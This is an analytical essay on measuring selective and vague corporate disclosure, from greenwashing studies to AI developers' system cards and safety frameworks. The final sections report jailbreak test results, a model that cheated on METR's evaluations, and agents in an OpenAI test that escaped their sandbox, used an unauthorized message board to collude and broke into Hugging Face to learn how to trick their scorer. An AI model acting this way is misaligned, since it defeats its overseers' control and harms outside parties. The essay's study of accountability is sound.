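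The model also makes candour fairly safe, because its activist punishes a firm only for hiding failures, never for admitting them or saying nothing. Real critics are less selective, and silence becomes more attractive than it is in the table if they punish firms for admitting failures, but less attractive if they punish silence.

### Measuring what is missing

A firm can publish many figures about trivial things, so simply counting its disclosures can mislead. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel instead measured selective disclosure by taking the percentage of a firm's environmental impacts for which it publishes a figure and subtracting the percentage of its total environmental damage that those impacts account for.

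A factory might have four impacts that cause 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent of its damage. If it publishes figures for only the last three, it discloses 75 percent of its impacts but only 30 percent of its damage, a gap of 45 points. If it publishes only the first, it discloses 25 percent of its impacts and 70 percent of its damage, a gap of −45 points. A positive gap means the firm has favoured disclosing its less harmful impacts.

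The data came from Trucost, a company that estimates environmental damage for investors. Trucost divided each firm's revenue among 464 industries and used national pollution registers to estimate what a business of that size and type would emit and consume. It then multiplied each quantity by a cost drawn from academic research, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas. It also searched the firm's reports, filings and website for each impact, and counted only figures that covered the firm's worldwide operations. A firm that admitted to releasing arsenic but didn't say how much got no credit. Trucost's estimates made the measure possible because they gave the researchers a list of what each firm could have disclosed.

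The sample covered 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, with 15,037 yearly observations. The average gap was −10 points, so on average companies disclosed somewhat more of their damage than a simple count of their figures would suggest. This is evidence against the idea that nearly every company greenwashes, at least in this sense of the word.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse than average had a gap about 10 points smaller. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) attribute this to greater scrutiny in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*. Heavy polluters might have more to gain from hiding their record, but regulators and campaigners watch them more closely, and the fear of getting caught outweighs the temptation.

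A country's number of environmental groups per head had no overall effect on its companies' gaps, and neither did its civil liberties and political rights. Both mattered for heavy polluters, whose gaps were already smaller and were smaller still in countries with more of these groups or stronger rights. Gaps were also about 10 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in a home country's ties to the rest of the world, although this result disappeared under one alternative method. A listing on a foreign stock exchange, which usually brings stricter financial reporting, was associated with a gap about 3 points smaller in the main regression. The text of Marquis and Toffel's working paper implies a difference about twice as large, which doesn't match its table.

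Scrutiny may not explain the whole pattern. In steel and cement, greenhouse gases account for most of the damage, and many companies publish a figure for them. A cement maker that publishes only that figure has a very low gap, even if campaigners have never scrutinized it. The researchers controlled for broad industry, but differences between heavy and light polluters within an industry could still produce some of the result. They also couldn't observe motives, and acknowledged that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent.

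The formula can't distinguish full disclosure from silence. A firm that publishes everything scores 100 minus 100, and one that publishes nothing scores 0 minus 0, so both have a gap of zero. Leaving out the silent firms hardly changed Marquis and Toffel's results. But if greater scrutiny drove some firms from selective disclosure into silence, as can happen in Lyon and Maxwell's model, their gap would fall to zero, which would look like an improvement. Anyone who uses the formula should also report how much each firm disclosed in total.

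### What AI developers leave out

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and customers' use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies disclosed enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little reason to aim for a high one.

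The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may be due to the scoring. The index also corresponds to only half of the formula. Each indicator counts for one point, so a developer gains as much from disclosing a routine fact about distribution as an important one about risk. A high score shows that a developer is open about many things, but not whether they include the most dangerous ones.

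System cards address danger more directly, but developers have sometimes published them late or not at all. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page card three weeks later, on 16 April. Critics noticed that the card didn't mention the company's own Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card six weeks later, on 20 August.

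These cases differ in seriousness. OpenAI had a reason that outsiders could dispute, which was that GPT-4.1 was less capable than some models it had already tested. Google called its release experimental, but the public could use it. xAI presented Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world and released it without a card. On launch day, xAI's selective disclosure gap would have been zero, the same as for a developer that had published everything. Coders should therefore measure each developer's disclosures on the day of release and again when the card appears. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which should make missing cards rarer there but doesn't guarantee informative ones.

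Developers may also be slow to disclose incidents. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Until the *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024, people judging OpenAI's claims about security lacked a fact that its employees had. The executives' reasoning was weaker than it would have been in an ordinary data breach, where customers are the likely victims, because OpenAI described its technology as potentially dangerous in the wrong hands.

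An incident log should record when the developer learned of an event, when it told the people affected and when it told the public, because a count of disclosures on a single date would not show delays. Some delay is reasonable while engineers fix the vulnerability the attacker used. After that, the developer should have to give a reason for each further month of delay.

### A weighted count of two system cards

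The cards for GPT-5 and Grok 4 both appeared in August 2025, so they are convenient for trying out the method. The count below covers eight topics and follows Trucost's rule that only a number qualifies as disclosure. A "yes" means that the card gives at least one numerical test result on the topic. Other choices of topics are possible, and the two sets of weights are invented. One set reflects the priorities of someone who worries mainly about catastrophes, and the other those of someone who worries mainly about everyday use.

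| Topic | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Weight: catastrophe | Weight: everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | 30 | 5 |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | 15 | 10 |
| Ability to do AI research | Yes | No | 30 | 5 |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | 5 | 30 |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Flattery of users | Yes | Yes | 5 | 15 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in web pages or files | Yes | Yes | 5 | 10 |
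| Factual errors | Yes | No | 5 | 15 |

OpenAI covered seven of the eight topics, or 87.5 percent, and xAI covered six, or 75 percent. With the catastrophe weights, OpenAI's weighted share is 95 percent and xAI's is 65 percent. Subtracting each firm's weighted share from its unweighted share gives a gap of −7.5 points for OpenAI and 10 for xAI, so xAI looks more selective. With the everyday weights, the weighted shares are 70 percent for OpenAI and 80 percent for xAI. The gaps are then 17.5 points and −5, and OpenAI looks more selective.

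The two rankings use the same two cards and differ only in their weights. xAI has the larger gap only if the combined weight of AI research and factual errors exceeds the weight of persuasion by more than 12.5 points. Reporting this threshold is more honest than reporting either ranking, because readers can apply their own weights.

The disclosures counted as "yes" also differ in value. xAI's result on persuasion came from MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get another model to say a secret word without noticing. The game may measure something about manipulation, but it is very different from changing a voter's mind or keeping a lonely teenager online. xAI still gets 30 points for it under the everyday weights. OpenAI supported some of its numbers with tests by outside organizations, but the count gives no extra credit for this. Trucost could treat a tonne of carbon dioxide as the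 same quantity whichever firm published it, whereas two developers' scores for the "same" danger may come from tests that have little in common.

### No price list for risks

Economists disagree about the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but they have methods for estimating it and decades of data on the effects of pollution. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which might cause no damage for years and then an enormous amount. Experts who agree on every test result can still disagree widely about how much that ability matters, because they disagree about whether a disaster is likely at all.

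Researchers have no agreed list of topics either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. That list is a reasonable starting point, but the code allows for other risks, and coders must decide how finely to divide each topic. Splitting "deception" into five kinds would reward a developer for publishing five small tests. Trucost avoided this problem because pollution registers already listed the substances.

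Researchers who code AI developers' safety disclosures also have no equivalent of Trucost's estimates of what each firm is hiding. An analyst can use revenue to make a fair guess at a cement maker's emissions, but not at whether an AI developer's latest model deceives its testers. If a row is empty, the developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it.

Trucost's rule, which counts anything short of a number as non-disclosure, is also too harsh for AI, because some omissions protect security. As with the "no proof" category, coders can make an exception for results that a named outsider has seen. A developer that withholds an attack method for security should still disclose that attacks succeeded, and it can usually publish the success rate without describing the method.

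A simpler method, which avoids much of this, is to check whether a developer's system card reports a result for each danger listed in its safety framework. This method needs no weights, and the developer can't complain that a critic chose the topics. It also applies a finding about silence from Lyon and Maxwell's model, since readers have good reason to think a company knows the result of a test it promised to run. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed this check.

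The check favours developers that promise little. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025, four months before it released GPT-5, so it broke no promise by leaving persuasion out of the card. Coders should therefore keep old versions of each framework and record what the developer has dropped.

Comparing a developer's disclosures with its own promises and recording the dates both work about as well for AI as for emissions. The weighted gap doesn't yet work as a score, because a critic can reverse the ranking by changing the weights. It can still show which disagreements about risk a ranking depends on, if whoever publishes the gap also publishes the weights.

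## Vague language and the software that looks for it

A company can write a lot about its environmental plans without promising anything it could be held to. TerraChoice's researchers could spot a vague claim on a shampoo bottle in seconds, but an annual report may run to hundreds of pages, and thousands of companies publish one every year. Researchers have therefore trained software to look for vague language in these reports.

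### The cheap talk index

Economists call talk cheap if it costs the speaker nothing and commits her to nothing. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured this for each company and year. Their software finds the paragraphs about climate in an annual report, picks out those that contain a commitment, and labels each commitment specific or vague. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague, so a report with 40 commitments, 18 of them vague, scores 0.45.

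A paragraph counts as specific only if it gives clear and tangible details about the company's own goals, actions or circumstances. "Commitments" include actions the company says it has already taken, so the index also covers vague statements about past actions.

The software is based on ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to writing about climate. Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues introduced it in *ClimateBert* (2021). They started with a small general-purpose model and trained it further on two million paragraphs, about half from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. In this kind of training, the model predicts hidden words, so nobody has to label the text. The extra training made it 48 percent better at these predictions.

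The researchers trained the software to recognize vagueness using paragraphs that people had already labelled. The *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists 1,000 paragraphs for training and another 320 for testing.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020, from companies in the MSCI World stock index. They wanted to know whether companies that joined voluntary climate initiatives were less vague:

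- Companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended what to report, were more vague. Their index was 2.5 to 8.5 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model.
- Companies that announced an emissions target checked by the Science Based Targets initiative were neither more nor less vague.
- Companies on the list of Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that puts pressure on large emitters, were less vague, by about 4 to 6 points.

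One plausible explanation is that any company can announce its support for recommendations, whereas shareholders ask follow-up questions. But the analysis compares different companies in the same sector and year, so it can't show that the investors made any company write more specifically. Climate Action 100+ chose its targets mainly for their emissions, and big emitters may already have had more to report.

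The researchers also concluded that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more. That conclusion depends on the years 2017 to 2020, when three of four estimates linked a higher index to faster growth in emissions. They found no significant link over the whole period from 2010. They compared each year's index with the change in emissions in the same year, so the result doesn't show that vague promises predict later increases in emissions.

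### How well the software reads

*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies that use software to look for signs of greenwashing in text. Most of the studies report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses cases or raises false alarms. ClimateBERT scores 99 at telling whether a paragraph is about climate.

The software's results are less impressive than they sound because simple word counts often do nearly as well. A method based only on how often words occur beat ClimateBERT at sorting text by the TCFD's recommendations. Fewer than half of the studies compared their software with a keyword method, and only 9 percent compared it with guessing.

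Software that relies on vocabulary can misclassify sentences. ClimateBERT's topic detector labels "The company produced 10 million solar panels this year" as a statement about climate, but not the same sentence about computers. Yet a solar panel manufacturer that writes this is only reporting its output, just as a computer manufacturer would be.

Test scores can also overstate how well the software works, because researchers usually test it on a collection in which about half the examples are relevant. Suppose a classifier misses one relevant paragraph in ten and wrongly flags one irrelevant paragraph in ten. Its F1 score on a balanced test would be 90. In a real set of 1,000 paragraphs with only 50 relevant ones, it would find 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 others. About two-thirds of the paragraphs it flagged would be irrelevant, and its F1 score would be 47.

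Vagueness is much harder to detect than topic. ClimateBERT scores 77 at telling specific paragraphs from vague ones, while two older, simpler methods score 75 and 76. The people who labelled the paragraphs hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In another study, annotators looking for green claims in marketing tweets reached 0.82. Deceptive rhetoric is also hard to detect. Even people scored only about 70 at identifying the excuses writers make for harmful behaviour, such as denying responsibility.

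If people can't agree on what is vague, the software can only learn the judgments of whoever labelled its examples. The resulting errors matter a great deal for a single company's score, but may not matter much for an average over thousands of reports if they are random. They may not be random, because an engineering firm's report is full of numbers and technical terms whether or not it promises anything.

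Researchers continue to use the classifiers in new settings. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) combines measures of commitment and specificity with measures of tone and ambition, and applies them to 828 US-listed companies. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) calculated the cheap talk index for large euro-area companies by classifying single sentences. But according to ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity*, the model was trained on paragraphs and may not perform well on sentences. A sentence such as "We will do this by 2030" is vague on its own but may be specific in context.

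### Why nobody has tested a greenwashing detector

The most important finding of Calamai and colleagues is that no dataset of verified greenwashing exists. Testing a spam detector requires messages known to be spam and messages known not to be. Greenwashing researchers instead have paragraphs that annotators labeled vague or specific. A score of 77 therefore means that the software often agrees with those annotators. It doesn't measure how many vague paragraphs misled a reader, or how many misleading paragraphs were specific.

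One study used linguistic features, such as length and hedging, to score companies' tweets for deception. A tweet that merely invited people to read about a company's "commitment to a #lowcarbon future" got a high greenwashing score. Without verified cases of greenwashing to check the scores against, nobody can say whether such mistakes are rare. Calamai and colleagues call an accusation based on untested signals "unfounded at best, and misleading or even defamatory at worst".

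One team came closer to a real test by comparing the social responsibility reports of companies that had violated environmental rules with those of companies that had not. The violators' reports were longer, more positive and harder to read, with more environmental content. This links writing style to the companies' conduct, although a company can break a pollution rule without misleading anyone about it.

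Calamai and colleagues suggest building a dataset from regulators' decisions, court rulings and investigative journalism. That would be a great improvement, but the dataset would have its own bias. Regulators mostly act on claims that someone complained about and that they think they can prove wrong, so software trained on their decisions might learn to find greenwashing that is easy to prosecute.

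### Matching claims to actions

A single label for a whole paragraph is crude, because a paragraph may describe both a finished project and an empty aspiration. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces A3CG, a dataset that breaks statements into smaller parts. Each part pairs an "aspect", which is what the company is talking about, with an "action", which is implemented, planned or indeterminate. "We have installed solar panels and will cut our water use" would give one implemented action and one planned action. "We recognize the importance of biodiversity" would be indeterminate.

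The dataset contains 2,004 statements from the sustainability reports of companies listed in Singapore. Annotators found 2,723 pairs in them and labelled 54 percent as implemented, 14 percent as planned and 33 percent as indeterminate. The annotators were all doing doctoral or postdoctoral research on sustainability, and they had to label 95 percent of their practice examples correctly before they could start.

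A3CG also tests whether software still works when companies write about new topics. The researchers divided the aspects into ten categories, such as waste management and data protection, then trained models on some categories and tested them on others. The specialized model that did best on new categories scored 48 on them, compared with 62 on familiar ones. Models trained without the relevant category typically missed even obvious aspects such as "carbon emissions". General-purpose language models from 2024 scored lower, but their scores barely dropped on new categories. Given a few examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43 on familiar categories and 42 on new ones. Newer models may well do better.

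The labels still depend entirely on what the company wrote. If a company invents a recycling programme and describes it in the past tense, the correct label is "implemented". Ong and colleagues acknowledge that A3CG is not meant to give a definitive verdict on greenwashing. Unlike with a single index, a reader can see which claim the software flagged as empty, and disagree.

### What large companies write about AI risks

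In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues applied similar methods to public documents about AI. They collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and coded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. They estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none.

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it. Across all companies, the risks mentioned most were not the ones experts thought most severe. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the sample contains only listed companies. The researchers also left out documents about individual models, where developers often give the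 most detail about risk.

A language model, GPT-5.2, did the first round of coding on 7,085 passages, and people reviewed every result. In a check on 500 passages, the model generally agreed with human coders more than the coders agreed with one another, both on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk and on which risks. Neither question covers how specific the passage is, which is probably harder to judge.

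A company can get credit for acknowledging a risk without saying anything about its own business. Intel got credit for acknowledging fraud because it wrote that people can manipulate language models into producing phishing emails. That would be just as true if Intel had never used AI. A coder looking for specificity would check whether Intel said which of its own products were at risk and what it had done about it.

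The researchers had also hoped to record this second part. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a measure was for, so the researchers dropped the plan. In A3CG's terms, the companies listed aspects and actions without connecting them. This is better evidence of vagueness than the counts of acknowledged risks, because a company that says "we have an AI governance committee" and "AI can be biased" hasn't said that the committee does anything about bias.

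Standard forms have not fixed the vagueness. Twenty-four organizations submitted reports in the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, and reviewers found the reports high-level and difficult to compare. A new version of the form, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could still complete it without naming any of the risks it faces.

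### Ten commitments from a safety framework

Safety frameworks are short enough for people to code by hand. The table paraphrases ten commitments from OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. They were chosen to try out the method, so the result is not a score for the whole document.

A useful commitment identifies an actor, a trigger, an action, a deadline and some evidence. OpenAI is the actor in all ten commitments, so the table leaves out the actor. A trigger counts if it doesn't depend on OpenAI's opinion of whether the step is worth taking. An action counts if an observer could tell whether OpenAI had done it. Evidence counts if OpenAI promises in the framework to publish something that bears on whether it kept the commitment.

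| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each frontier model before releasing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If a model reaches "High" capability, add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If a model reaches "Critical" capability, halt development until adequate safeguards have been specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
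| Publish test results and the reasons for major releases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have outsiders test capabilities, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | No | Yes | No | No |
| Have outsiders test safeguards, if OpenAI thinks it warranted | No | Yes | No | No |
| Improve its understanding of dangers it doesn't yet formally track | No | No | No | No |
| Document the decisions of its internal safety advisory group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
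| Investigate reported breaches of the framework "appropriately" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Say so publicly before relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To calculate a cheap talk index, the coder has to decide how many gaps make a commitment vague. If a commitment counts as specific when its trigger and action are clear, five of the ten are vague and the index is 0.5. If every element has to be clear, eight are vague and the index is 0.8.

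Two of the triggers are also disputable because OpenAI decides what counts as a "frontier" model or a "major" release. It used that discretion when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A coder who rejected both triggers would get an index of 0.7 even under the looser rule.

The columns are more informative than the index. Seven commitments have a clear trigger and seven have a clear action, but only four have a deadline and only four promise evidence. The framework is clearer about what OpenAI will do than about when it will do it or how readers would know. Because it sets no deadline for publishing results, a developer with the same wording could publish them weeks after a model's release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without breaking its promise.

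The index also weights all commitments equally. Whether the safeguards on a dangerous model "sufficiently minimize" the risk matters far more than whether an advisory group keeps minutes, but each counts for one-tenth of the score.

### Honest vagueness and cheap detail

OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody knows how strong the safeguards on a dangerous model have to be. In a young field, a vague standard may be more honest than a precise one, because a company that promised to block 99.9 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon would be pretending to know that 99.9 percent is enough.

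This is a good defence of a vague action, but not of a missing deadline or missing evidence. A developer that doesn't yet know how to measure a danger can still promise to publish what it has learned by a set date. It can also say what it doesn't know, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Coding the parts of a commitment separately allows for honest uncertainty, which a single label doesn't.

Specific commitments may also be worth very little. xAI's rule that a model should lie less than half the time on one test has a number, a named test and a clear way to fail, but it would still permit a very dishonest model. A company can also improve its index without improving its conduct. If OpenAI added ten trivial but specific promises to the ten in the table, its index under the looser rule would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Deleting the five vague promises would lower it to zero, even though one of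 them requires safeguards on dangerous models.

Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that firms adjust the wording of their reports to suit the algorithms investors use to read them. They give this as a reason to prefer language models to keyword searches, but firms can learn to tailor their wording to language models too.

A company can use a chatbot to turn vague safety claims into specific ones. Given "We take security seriously", a chatbot can write "Our security team reviews access to model weights every quarter and reports its findings to the chief information security officer" in a second, without knowing whether the company has such a team. A classifier would be right to label the new sentence specific. Detail never proved that a company was sincere, but someone used to have to find it out or make it up. Now a company can generate twenty versions of a paragraph and publish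 the one the classifier scores highest.

Text analysis therefore carries over partly to AI safety claims. Software is useful for finding relevant passages in thousands of corporate reports, as Saeri and colleagues did, and people can code commitments for their trigger, action, deadline and evidence. The cheap talk index is a poor fit for frontier developers. Random errors may cancel out over 14,584 annual reports, but only a few companies publish safety frameworks, and one disputed word can move a company's score by ten points. Researchers would do better to publish the full coding of each framework and repeat it for every new version, so readers can see when a company drops a deadline.

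## Checking claims against independent measurements

Coding a company's words can show that a claim is vague, but rarely that it is false. To show that, researchers have to measure what the claim describes, using an instrument the company doesn't control. For example, Kim and Lyon compared utilities' reported emissions cuts with federal fuel records, and engineers in West Virginia attached gas analysers to diesel cars.

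### How engineers caught Volkswagen

In the United States, a new car model has to pass a laboratory emissions test, in which it runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure what European diesels emitted on American roads. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, the award was about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget the university had proposed.

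For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars on city, highway and hill routes in California with portable analysers on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times as much on hilly rural roads. Yet in the official test at the California regulator's laboratory, the first two cars both emitted about half the limit or less. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

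The road results alone did not prove fraud. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and tested them with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, but they limited their conclusions to the three cars. That October, an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesel cars found that they emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road, so a large gap between road and laboratory emissions was common. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it admitted cheating only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

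EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that software in about 590,000 cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software relied on cues such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A week after issuing that notice in September 2015, the EPA announced it would start screening cars for such "defeat devices".

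A small team could do this because anyone can buy a car, drive it on a public road and look up the legal limit. But 16 months passed between the engineers' report and the EPA's notice, and only a regulator with power over Volkswagen's sales could get an explanation.

### Methane leaks and net-zero pledges

Oil and gas companies have often estimated their methane leaks by counting their equipment and multiplying by a typical leak rate. Researchers can check these estimates with satellites. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so they can measure the light reflected off the ground to work out how much of the gas is in the air. They then use wind data to estimate how fast it is escaping. In 2020 a team led by Yuzhong Zhang used this method on the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States. The team estimated that the basin released 2.7 million tonnes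 of methane a year, more than twice the figure from equipment-based inventories.

The team's satellite divided the ground into areas several kilometres across, and one area may contain wells belonging to many companies. Other satellites can pick out a single site, but only if the leak is large and the sky is clear. A high total therefore shows that somebody's figures are wrong, but it may not be possible to tell whose they are.

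People who assess net-zero pledges have no instrument to measure them with. Assessors for the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which the NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, grade how much a company discloses about its climate plans and whether those plans are credible. The Monitor has covered 55 companies in four editions since 2022, according to NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). The 2025 edition covered 20 companies in technology, fashion, food and cars. None reached even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025).

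According to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, the 2024 edition found that 51 large companies planned a median emissions cut of about 30 percent by 2030, while limiting warming to 1.5°C required at least 43 percent. From the same starting point, a company that cut emissions by 30 percent would emit 23 percent more than one that cut them by 43 percent.

The companies supplied both the plans and the emissions data, so the Monitor can expose an inadequate promise but not a false emissions figure. The 43 percent norm is also debatable, because it is a global figure and a steelmaker may not be able to cut emissions as fast as a software company. Still, the comparison helps show whether a promise is adequate, which more disclosure alone does not. Companies now publish more climate data than ever, but Amin (2026), in *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?*, describes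 a growing gap between what they promise and what they deliver.

| Requirement | Diesel cars | Methane | Net-zero pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre | Tonnes of methane per year | Percentage cut in emissions |
| Instrument | Portable exhaust analyser | Satellite | None |
| Access | A car and a public road | A clear sky | Company reports |
| Norm | The legal limit | The reported inventory | The cut needed to limit warming |

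### What outside testers can check

Testing an AI model is most like testing a Volkswagen when anyone can download the model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models chosen for comparison. A US agency may have its own reasons to publicize Chinese models' failings, but anyone who doubts the result can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

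Most frontier models run only on their developers' computers, so outsiders must either test what the public can use or ask the developer for earlier and deeper access. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. That contradicts any claim that one of those systems always refuses dangerous requests. The institute's testers needed longer to break some newer systems, which is consistent with the more modest claim that safeguards are improving.

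Outside tests can also show which protections matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with several layers of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the outer layers, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. A customer who read only that the model was "trained to be safe" would not have known how much its safety depended on those outer layers.

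According to the trade publication R&D World, the non-profit METR could not settle on a figure for how long a software task the same model could complete, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. An exhaust analyser is useful because the car can't tamper with it, but testers of AI models can no longer assume that a model can't tamper with their measurements.

### Safety scores that measure ability

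Even a reliable test may measure the wrong thing. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues that shares its title with the earlier forum post, examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measured general ability instead.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and called it the capabilities score. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the order is the same, and −100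 percent means that it is reversed.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick wording | −31.4% |
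| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that, by that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A developer could train a bigger model and announce progress on safety because its TruthfulQA score rose, even though it also knew more about biological weapons.

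Their best example is calibration, which means being right as often as one's stated confidence implies. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident in each of its answers and gets 60 percent right, while another is 90 percent confident and gets 90 percent right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so the models score 0.24 and 0.09. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

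A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If smarter models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off, and a developer may say so, but it can't fairly credit the improvement to its safety work. The "around half" figure also depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because some researchers use it to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, but many developers would call it a test of ability.

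The models in the study are now old, so its percentages may not hold for current ones, but anyone with enough scores can repeat the calculation. Ren and several of the same colleagues later built MASK, the test xAI adopted, to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products, on virtual computers meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

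Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on an inquiry by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, for which they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a shorter account of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to trick the automatic scorer.

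OpenAI had made at least three relevant public statements. One, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which Insurance Journal (2025) covered that December, listed access controls, monitoring and "egress controls", which restrict what leaves a network, among the company's protections. Protections of the same kind failed in July. But OpenAI was describing how it would stop people misusing its models, not how it would contain its own tests, and it said no system could prevent all misuse.

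On 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that in testing Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents' activity. A more persistent internal model led the attack, and Sol agents repeated one of the methods and copied some private data. The attack is consistent with the system card, but it suggests that the tests behind the card provided little evidence about what Sol would do alongside a stronger model.

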